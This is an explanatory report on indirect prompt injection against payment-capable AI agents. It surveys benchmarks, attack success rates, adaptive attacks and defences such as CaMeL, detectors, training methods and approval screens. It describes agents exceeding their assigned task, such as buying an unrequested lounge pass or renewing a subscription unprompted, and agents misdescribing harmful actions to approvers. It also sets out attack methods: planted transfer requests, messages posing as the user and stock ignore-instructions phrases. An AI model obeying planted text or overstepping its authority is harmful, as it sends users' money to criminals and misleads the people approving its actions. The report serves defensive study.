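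These models only had to write a summary and had no way to pay anyone. Most of the injections were also unrelated to the task, whereas paying the $3 fee appeared to solve a problem the agent was working on. The 1.6% figure therefore doesn't contradict Zscaler's test, in which four models paid, and neither result can be used to estimate how often agents in ordinary use would pay a criminal.

### Whether anyone has lost money

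None of these sources confirms that anyone lost money because an agent followed instructions planted by a criminal. Neither does the larger collection that Chen and colleagues gathered from live websites.

*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an incident database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), states that the two campaigns Zscaler found caused financial losses and that the harm was "realized, not just potential". However, Zscaler's report identifies no victim, and the only agents it describes making payments were in its own test. The OECD labels the entry's text as AI-generated and says that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views.

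The closest thing to evidence of a loss is the cryptocurrency wallet on the licence-fee site. Zscaler found that the wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the fee. Zscaler suggests that the wallet's owner may have used it in earlier attacks. The transactions don't show whether a person or an agent sent the money, or why.

Losses could also have gone unnoticed, because a $3 charge for a software key looks like a normal business expense. If a company had paid the October invoice, its bank would probably have recorded the payment as ordinary invoice fraud. To show that the planted text played a part, an investigator would need the original email, including its invisible characters, and a log showing that the agent had forwarded it. Without that log, the investigator could not rule out that the controller had believed the bill and forwarded it personally.

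## A simulated bank assistant: what training and filters change

Researchers can record every step of a fraud in a simulated bank, whereas investigators seldom have a full log of a real one. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, or shared set of tests, in which an agent works with simulated email, team chat, travel and banking software. The researchers invented the accounts and messages, so these are controlled experiments and no real money moves.

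In one banking task, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill saved as a text file. The assistant has to open the file, find out what to pay and make a transfer. To simulate an attack, the benchmark plants text in something the assistant will read during the task, where an outsider could plausibly have written it. One of the attacker's goals is to make the assistant send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

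Removing tools gives only limited protection here, as in the bookkeeper's case, because the assistant needs the payment tool to pay the bill. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

### How the benchmark keeps score

The banking tests pair each of 16 user tasks with each of 9 attacker goals, for a total of 144 cases. AgentDojo reports the attack success rate and two measures of useful work. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the assistant completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.

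Ordinary program code determines each result by checking what changed, for example whether a transfer went through. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because planted text that fooled the assistant might fool the judge too.

Suppose a hypothetical bank assistant completes 12 of the 16 tasks when nobody attacks, a benign utility of 75%. In the 144 attacked cases, it does what the attacker wants 36 times, so the attack success rate is 25%. It completes the user's task without doing harm 90 times, so utility under attack is 62.5%. In the other 18 cases, neither the user nor the attacker gets what they wanted, perhaps because the assistant stopped halfway.

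If the bank adds a filter that halts the assistant whenever a document looks suspicious, the attacker succeeds in only 9 cases, or 6.25%, which is three quarters lower than before. But the filter also halts the assistant on some harmless bills, so the assistant completes 8 of the 16 ordinary tasks instead of 12, a third fewer.

### From GPT-4o to newer models

In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models in all four kinds of software. Their main attack was a message that claimed to come from the user and asked the assistant to do the attacker's task first. GPT-4o completed 69.0% of tasks without an attack and 50.1% under attack, and it carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed more tasks without an attack (78.2%) and carried out the attacker's goal less often (33.9%).

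Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate, 1.0%, but it completed only 25.4% of its ordinary tasks. The researchers point out that a weak model may try to follow the planted text and fail. A low rate for such a model is therefore not good evidence that it resists attacks.

The attack message addressed the model and the user by name. Using the correct names raised the success rate only slightly, from 45.8% without names to 47.7%, but naming the wrong model cut it to 23.7% and naming the wrong user cut it to 23.2%. A criminal sending the same email to thousands of strangers would therefore do better to leave names out.

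All ten models are now old, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900 pairs of user and attacker tasks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses the benchmark to compare 13 models from six providers.

In 2026, He and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 882 attacked cases. A well-known command to ignore earlier instructions worked in 1.5% of them, while the message posing as the user's own worked in 33.0%. They suspect, as do Ye and colleagues, that recent models have learned the best-known attack wordings.

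### Starting a theft and finishing it

Another benchmark, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Nine of the instructions form a separate class for financial harm and account for 153 cases. One of these instructions presents a $3,000 transfer as the monthly mortgage payment.

An agent based on GPT-4 followed the planted instructions in 23.6% of all cases. When the researchers began the instructions with a stock phrase telling the model to ignore everything else, the rate rose to 47.0%. The rate for direct-harm attacks, which include unlocking the user's front door as well as moving money, rose from 14.7% to 33.3%. With the same phrase, Claude 2's overall rate fell from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because the phrase made the attack easier to recognise.

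InjecAgent starts each case just after the agent has read the planted text. In its direct-harm cases, an attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to call the harmful tool. In AgentDojo, the agent has to reach the planted text on its own, and the attacker's task can take up to twenty steps, so the two benchmarks' rates are not comparable.

WASP, a 2025 benchmark for browser agents, separately measures how often an agent starts the attacker's task and how often it completes it. In the bank example, an agent that opened the transfer page because of the planted text would have started the task, but would complete it only when the money left the account.

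Agents can start an attacker's task much more often than they complete it. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, report that an agent using Llama 3.3 70B with no added defence started the attacker's task in 20.2% of WASP's cases and completed it in 2.4%. These percentages are consistent with 17 and 2 cases out of 84. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP's attack success rates as 16% to 86%, but that range is for how often agents started the attacker's task.

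The agents in WASP's first tests were easy to divert, but they usually lacked the skill to finish what the attacker wanted. This lack of skill protected their users only by accident, and more capable agents may not have the same limitation. In the LoginTrap experiment, most of the agents that clicked the fake login button went on to give away details.

### Marking the bill as untrusted

One defence is to mark untrusted text, as Microsoft does in Copilot with Spotlighting. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three methods: putting special symbols around the text, inserting a marker throughout it, or encoding it. In the operating instructions, the developer tells the model to treat marked text only as information. The planted request for a transfer is marked like the rest of the bill, so the model is meant to treat it as information too.

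Google tried a version of this in Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that the software inserted a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. The tokens worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an injection, which made the model less likely to read them as commands. This explanation suggests that the tokens disrupt an attacker's wording more than they show the model who wrote the text. The researchers expected the method to work less well in some languages.

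Marking untrusted text has little downside, because the assistant still receives the whole bill and no filter can wrongly block it. In the original AgentDojo tests, putting symbols around such text raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 50.0% to 55.6%. But in the 2026 tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, marking made almost no difference to how often the message posing as the user's own succeeded, which was 34.8% of cases with marks and 33.0% without. The model could still read the planted request, which still looked like something its user might want.

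### Training the model to ignore instructions in the bill

Training is meant to change how the model responds to the planted text. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) gave a model separate channels for the instruction and the data. Software puts reserved markers between the two and removes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker cannot forge the boundary. The researchers then trained the model on examples with an extra instruction in the data, teaching it to answer as though that instruction were not there.

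In the simulated bank, the user's instruction "pay this bill" would go in the instruction channel and the bill in the data channel. The trained model should treat the transfer request planted in the bill as part of the bill's text.

With StruQ, every hand-written attack the researchers tried succeeded less than 2% of the time. Two kinds of automatically refined attack, which had each succeeded 97% of the time against Llama without StruQ, still succeeded 9% and 58% of the time. The researchers found little or no loss of usefulness on a general test of following instructions, but that test did not require the model to use tools.

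A successor, *SecAlign* (2024), trains the model on pairs of answers. For each example x, which contains a planted instruction, there is a good answer y₊ that does the user's task and a bad answer y₋ that obeys the planted text. Training reduces this loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. With β set to 1, if training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

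The training examples are everyday requests, such as writing a recipe, with an unrelated question planted in the data. The developers hope the model will handle a bill the same way.

He and colleagues tested both methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on AgentDojo's banking and chat tasks with Llama 3 8B, a small model. No attack succeeded against either method, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 35.3% to 17.6% with StruQ and to 23.5% with SecAlign. These percentages match 12, 6 and 8 tasks out of 34, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

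The Meta-SecAlign paper traces part of this loss of usefulness to a flaw in the training examples. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the assistant to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. A model whose training examples always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data returned an empty reply. It had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in this task was the user's request.

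The researchers fixed this by putting about half the planted instructions at the beginning. They also trained the model on its own earlier answers instead of answers written by an older model. When both versions were trained on the model's own answers, changing the position of the planted instructions raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. The attack success rate was 1.9%, compared with 14.7% for the original Llama 3.3 70B.

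The trained model also did better at ordinary tasks than the original, which completed 59.8%. He and colleagues saw a similar improvement and attributed most of it to better formatting. The original model often made small errors when calling a tool, such as leaving out a closing brace, and the training reduced these errors. A model that already formats its calls correctly would probably gain much less.

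### A separate detector

A detector scans the bill before the assistant does, and the software can then stop the task or remove any text the detector flags. The assistant's model needs no changes, so a bank could add a detector to a model it rents from another company.

Genuine bills also contain payment requests, so a detector can block them, as a filter on suppliers' bank details would. In the original AgentDojo tests, a detector from Protect AI reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 8%, but utility under attack fell from 50.0% to 21.1%.

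In the 2026 tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the detector reduced task completion even when there was no attack. The assistant completed 53 of 92 ordinary tasks (57.6%) without the detector and 30 (32.6%) with it.

PromptArmor uses a general-purpose language model to find planted instructions and delete only those, so the rest of the bill reaches the assistant, which can still pay it. With this defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 54.3% of ordinary tasks, only three fewer tasks than without it. The extra model call increased the average time per task from 11.5 to 21.1 seconds. He and colleagues also got past PromptArmor with text written as a routine company procedure.

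The table shows their results for the message that posed as the user's own.

| Model | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 57.6% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Marking (Spotlighting) | 56.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Detector (Protect AI) | 32.6% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Detector (PIGuard) | 34.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Removal of planted text (PromptArmor) | 54.3% | 0.5% |
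| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 59.8% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Training (Meta-SecAlign) | 78.3% | 0.8% |

When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than real detections. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 honest bills a month and one with a planted instruction. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of honest bills will hold back 20 of them, and it may catch the one attack. Staff who have to release 20 good bills for every bad one may start approving flagged bills without looking.

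### What happens when the attacker adapts

All the attack success rates in the table come from fixed text that was not tailored to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences with attacks that they adapted to each one. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Some of the 12 protect against jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

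In the AgentDojo tests, an automated search revised the planted text after each failure, making up to 800 attempts per case. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate against marking rose from 28% for a fixed attack to 99%. It rose from 15% to 90% against the Protect AI detector and from 0% to 71% against PIGuard. Against the Meta-SecAlign model, it rose from 5% to 96%.

A fixed test can overstate a model's resistance to attack. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in every case, but the search eventually succeeded in 75% of cases. Half of those successes took 58 attempts or fewer.

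These percentages are the share of cases in which an attack succeeded within 800 attempts, not the share of single emails that worked. Nasr and colleagues drew their 80 cases from the chat, travel and office tasks and left out the bank because they considered banking less realistic for agents at the time. That reason is weaker now that there are shopping and payment agents, but the results still can't be read as rates for the bill.

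The team also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to get planted text past the defences and beat every challenge. Both the people and the automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%.

He and colleagues adapted the same search method for 61 AgentDojo cases. With 200 attempts per case, it succeeded against the trained model, Meta-SecAlign, in 24.6% of cases, compared with 96% in the earlier search. The smaller number of attempts probably explains only part of the gap, since the earlier search had usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The two teams also used different cases and versions of the search. PromptArmor let through none of the fixed attacks on these cases but 29.5% of the adaptive ones.

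The studies also found different effects of marking on task completion. Nasr and colleagues found that it reduced the share of tasks Llama 3.3 70B completed from 56.7% to 39.2%, whereas He and colleagues recorded an increase from 59.8% to 66.3%. A bank would have to measure the effect in its own application.

A criminal usually gets less feedback than these researchers, who could see how the assistant responded and try again. A criminal who emails a bill to a stranger may never learn why the attack failed, but may be able to practise on the same assistant first, as Guardio did with Comet.

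Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they stop careless attacks. The team did not test designs such as CaMeL, which set the assistant's plan before it reads untrusted text, because they are built in a way that would block most of the chosen attacks.

### Rates for 2026 models

The number of attempts matters just as much for newer models. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, planted instructions revised up to 64 times per task succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model.

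If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of about 0.6% per attempt would produce that 31% (1 − 0.994^64 ≈ 0.32). The real attempts were not independent, since each revision built on earlier failures, but the calculation shows that the success rate against the same model could accurately be reported as under 1% per attempt or nearly a third over 64 attempts.

Models also differed widely in the tests of Google's sample payment software. In single-attempt trials, the false claim about a discontinued product almost never worked on Claude Opus 5, but it worked over 40% of the time on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The claim contained no command, so training a model to ignore commands in untrusted text would not necessarily help. Those rates can't predict how often the same models would obey a planted request for a transfer.

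### What a 1% rate means for ten thousand bills

An attacker who sends many emails cares about the total number of successes. If each email that reaches a working assistant has a 1% chance of causing a transfer, 5,000 such emails will cause 50 transfers on average. The chance of at least one success also grows quickly, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. If the attempts are independent, it is 63% after 100 emails and 95% after 300.

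Most emails would never reach an assistant that can pay and has been asked to handle the bill. As an invented example, suppose a criminal emails 10,000 bills containing a planted instruction. If 5% of the recipients have an assistant that can make payments, and half of those ask it to handle the bill, 250 assistants read the instruction. If the instruction works 1% of the time, the criminal can expect 2.5 transfers and has a 92% chance of at least one. At $2,000 per transfer, the campaign brings in $5,000 on average, and the emails cost very little to send.

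A defence that cut the rate to 0.1% would reduce the average to 0.25 transfers per campaign and the chance of any success to 22%. That would be a large improvement for the people who receive the bills, but the criminal could still expect about one transfer for every four campaigns unless the defence also made campaigns harder to run.

Attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the same email sent to the same model will often have the same result. This doesn't change the average number of transfers, but it makes outcomes more uneven, with many campaigns getting no transfers and a few getting many. In the Nasr competition, for example, the share of successful submissions against GPT-5 on one travel task protected by a detector rounded to 0.0%, yet someone found wording that worked.

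An average across many tasks can hide the same problem. In AgentDojo's 144 banking cases, an attack success rate of 0.7% could mean that the attack works every time for one combination of request and planted text. A criminal who found that combination would have far better than a 1% chance of success against any user who made that request.

Sending thousands of copies also carries a risk for the attacker, because an email provider that catches one can block the rest. To avoid this, the attacker would have to vary the wording, and some of the variations would probably work less well on the assistant.

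## Application designs that limit the damage

Marking, training and detection all try to keep a model from following planted text, but attackers who adapt can often get past them. Developers can instead assume that the model will follow some planted text, and design the application so that it can do little harm when that happens. The main example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

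### One model plans and another reads

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models. The planner receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted content. The reader sees emails and web pages but has no tools. The planner handles the reader's results by label, such as "email summary 1", without seeing the text.

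In CaMeL, the planner writes its whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*, ordinary software called the interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools. The interpreter also attaches a record to every value, showing where the value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a set of rules before each tool call.

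Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the bill in the latest email. The planner might write:

```
email = get_latest_email()
bill = ask_reader("Find the account number and amount due", email)
send_money(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the firm's correspondence to a stranger, the model that reads the email may try to follow it. But that model cannot call tools, and the interpreter runs the same three-line program, which has no forwarding step, whatever the email contains.

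Planted text can still change what the reader returns, for example by replacing the supplier's account number with the criminal's. The third line would then pay the criminal. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the DeepMind researchers with finding this flaw in the two-model design.

CaMeL's records of origin address it. Nikolaou and colleagues write a suitable rule for payments as a formula:

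AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point in every possible run". A value is tainted if it came from an untrusted source or from another tainted value. The rule means that the assistant must never send money if an outsider could have supplied the recipient or the amount. CaMeL checks its rules as the program runs, while CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks many of them before the program calls any tool.

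Under this rule, the interpreter stops the bookkeeper's payment. It would also stop payment of a genuine bill, because the supplier's real account number comes from the email too. The application can then ask the bookkeeper to approve the payment. The forwarding attack fails without the bookkeeper's involvement, but the bookkeeper has to judge whether the account number is correct.

For existing suppliers, the planner could avoid that question by taking the account number from the firm's own supplier records and only the amount from the email. The rule would then need an exception for tainted amounts, perhaps up to a limit. This works only if an incoming email cannot change the supplier records.

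### Security and usefulness in tests

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL, in its original tests on AgentDojo, stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests by other researchers found similar security but a much larger loss of usefulness.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with CaMeL's rules on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, reports a run on all four kinds of AgentDojo software. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the same 97 ordinary tasks without attacks.

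| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues: banking, GPT-5.2, rules off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| The same, rules on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues: banking, MiMo-v2.5, rules off | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| The same, rules on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |
| *SecureClaw*: all four kinds of software | 29 of 97 (29.9%) | 0 of 629 |
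| Nikolaou and colleagues: all four, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 (50.5%) | Not tested |

The attack figures from Garby and colleagues cover only the runs that finished. Separating the two models stopped all but 5 of 622 attacks, even with the rules off. In about two thirds of the banking cases, the attack needed a tool that the user's task did not, such as the payment tool when the user asked only for a summary of recent transactions.

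The rules nearly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped only the last 1% of attacks, but they would probably matter more against a criminal who knew how the application worked. Such a criminal would have little reason to ask for new actions and would instead try to change the account number, which separation alone does not protect.

Two of the five successful attacks exploited a request to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner wrote a loop that could turn each instruction in the file into a tool call, so whoever wrote the file could once again choose the assistant's actions.

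The rules also block legitimate tasks. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked 17 of the 97 tasks even with no attack, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks. Another 22 tasks failed under both systems because the plan did not do what the user wanted. The researchers expect a stronger planning model to help with those failures.

The exact rates are uncertain, partly because Garby's team and the SecureClaw researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own systems. However, CaMeL completed 6 of the 16 banking tasks (37.5%) in the CaMeLoT test, the same rate that Garby's team found with different models.

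CaMeL also costs more to run because the model reads and writes more text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and found that, for the median task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* that developers of existing products would also have to rebuild the software that coordinates the agent's tools.

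The tracking itself can also have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL plan inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted. After such a step, the interpreter would no longer have a record that an account number came from an email.

### When the planned action contains a false fact

Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent whose planner can declare in advance that it will accept a particular outside value for a sensitive action. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the ordinary banking tasks, twice CaMeL's rate with rules enabled. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

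Both successful attacks came from the same case. The user asked the assistant to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. According to Garby and colleagues, the CaMeL paper reports a successful attack of the same kind and places it outside the threats CaMeL covers.

The most important limit for fraud arises when the assistant performs the action its user requested and the attacker supplies only the details. If the planner hasn't given permission in advance, Randori blocks the false payment, but it must also block an honest payment from the same file. Both payments have the same record of origin, which doesn't show which account belongs to the supplier.

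A false warning in a summary is even harder to stop. When a user asks for a summary of an email, the plan is to fetch the email, have the reader summarise it and show the result. If planted text makes the reader add that the user's password has been stolen, the interpreter still carries out the plan as the user intended. In Willison's 2023 design, the planner displays the summary without seeing its contents, so it cannot detect the warning. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output as one of three gaps in CaMeL and proposes filtering the output, but legitimate emails also contain phone numbers and security notices.

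Records of where data came from could still help here if the application showed them. In the TechCorp demonstration, an application that tracked the account number itself could have shown that the number came from an outsider's email, regardless of which reference the model attached.

Browser agents are also hard to restrict with rules, because a rule can check the recipient in a call to a payment tool, but a click specifies only a position on the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the separation of planning and reading to agents that operate a computer through its screen in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The planner had to prepare for many possible screens without seeing any of them. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

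The researchers then showed how an attacker could mislead this agent without adding an action to its plan. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The same method could send a shopper's agent to a fake shop.

### Keeping raw text away from the main agent

CaMeL's planner must write its program before it receives any outside data. In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the main agent can instead decide what to do as it goes along. Each tool call gets a separate worker agent, which reads the raw result and returns only specified fields in a fixed format, so the main agent never sees the original email or web page.

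On AgentDojo, this isolation alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.19%. Adding checks on the workers' tool calls and a step that cleans suspicious content reduced it to 0.78%. The full system completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, about the same as an undefended agent (63.5%), so it avoided the large loss of usefulness seen in the CaMeL reruns.

Wen and colleagues attribute the benefit to keeping planted text from staying in the main agent's context, where it can influence every later decision. In four-step tasks without defenses, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the planted text arrived in the first step, 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third.

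A fixed format can keep out a paragraph of instructions, but a criminal's account number has the same format as a supplier's, so AgentSys still needs another way to check the number before a payment.

### Simpler measures and the steps they interrupt

A firm can take some precautions without redesigning its assistant. They work at different points in a fraud, so one may stop an attack that another misses.

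| Measure | Step it interrupts | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Remove invisible characters | Hidden text reaches the model | Visible text and text hidden by page styling |
| Restrict links and images | The user opens a phishing page, or private data leaves in a web address | A false phone number or account number |
| Withhold payment and sending tools | The agent acts on what it has read | A false answer that the user acts on |
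| Allow only approved payees | Money goes to a stranger | Fraud by an approved payee |
| Limit spending | The agent makes a large payment | A series of small payments |
| Check new bank details by another channel | The firm pays a changed account | A fake shop whose details were false from the start |

Removing invisible characters would have deleted the October invoice's instruction to the agent, but the false bill would still have reached the financial controller. An application can also restrict which links the agent itself opens. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of a travel assistant that visits only addresses returned by trusted sources, never addresses it builds itself. This would stop planted text from making the assistant add private information to a web address and open it.

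Meta's rule is that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: reading untrusted content, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or another reliable check should be in place.

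Paying a bill from an email needs all three. The firm could remove one by letting the assistant read mail only from known suppliers, although a criminal who had taken over a supplier's mailbox would still get through. It could also let the assistant prepare payments but not send them. Starting a new session before the payment would clear planted commands from the context, but if the assistant carried over a false account number from the old session, the money would still go to the wrong account.

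An assistant that only reads the user's mail and writes summaries complies with the rule but can still pass on a phishing message. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response, which it considers one of the less serious results of prompt injection.

Spending limits have a similar gap. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a hypothetical invoice-processing agent that pays to renew an expiring document-signing subscription so that it can continue its work. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a new contract. OpenAI recommends restricting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for new commitments. The example involves no attacker, but the site that asked agents for a $3 licence fee relied on them reasoning in the same way.

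Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, tested software that both required a recorded confirmation before any high-risk action and checked details such as the recipient against approved lists. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 4.3% to 0.5%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, by 6.9 percentage points to 79.7%.

In a separate test with adaptive attacks, the model proposed the harmful action in 53.3% of cases, and the confirmation check stopped every one. An attacker cannot create the software's own record of an agreement by planting text that says the user has agreed. Yin did not study human approvers, so these results don't show how often a person would have confirmed the harmful action.

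### People approve too much

Many products depend on user confirmation, including Comet for logins and purchases and Copilot for sending email from Outlook. In its August 2026 guidance, OpenAI told companies to require new permission or stronger approval for sensitive actions.

A permission request protects users only if they refuse the harmful action. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. The agent took these actions without prompt injection, but a user would see the same kind of request after an attack.

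People who had to approve every action still approved 40.3% of those outside their assigned task. The rate was 32.4% excluding a harmless-looking call to confirm a flight, which 88.2% approved. Some people may have wanted the lounge pass, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about an unassigned action, they approved it 66.8% of the time. This group blocked fewer unassigned actions than the people who were asked to approve every action.

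Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and computer files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent had automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear.

Experience does not fully protect users either. Willison, who warns about this fatigue in discussing CaMeL, mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while jet-lagged.

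### Whether the request shows the real action

An attentive user can still approve a fraud if the request is misleading. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) demonstrates this with a staged web page. The user asks the agent to save a transfer as a draft, but the page's only button, labelled "Save draft", sends 5,000 to an attacker. A confirmation based on the button's label describes saving a draft, whereas one based on the data the button submits shows the transfer, the recipient and the amount.

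The agent may also misdescribe the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo with simulated approvers who followed set patterns. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. When the agent wrote the description, the attack succeeded 54% of the time, and requiring a one-time code instead did no better. When separate software displayed the real action, the rate fell to 3% for an approver who compared the details exactly.

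That improvement disappeared if the approver trusted the agent's explanation, which still appeared on the same screen. The attack success rate went back up to 54%, then fell to 5% when the researchers removed the explanation. A screen with only the payee and amount let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full version, because some attacks changed an email's text or added a recipient.

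Even an accurate description of an agent's next step can leave out what earlier steps did. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Planted text in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into the report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name are correct, but the file contains data that the user said not to send.

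The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge requests of this kind, along with harmless requests and more obvious violations. Each person used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
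| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Half of the requests were unsafe, which may have made the volunteers more suspicious than an office worker who sees one false bill among a thousand genuine ones.

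The last screen also depends on software that can trace where a file's contents came from. In a separate test without volunteers, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a person would have received no warning about the rest.

People may also relax when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that made a check fail but often missed those that caused no visible failure, even when they felt confident. A payment to the wrong account can also look normal, because the bank accepts it and the assistant reports that it has paid the bill.

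The approval screen for the bookkeeper's payment could show that the account number came from today's email and differs from the one the firm used last month. The bookkeeper would then have a specific reason to call the supplier, on a number the firm already had, before approving the payment.
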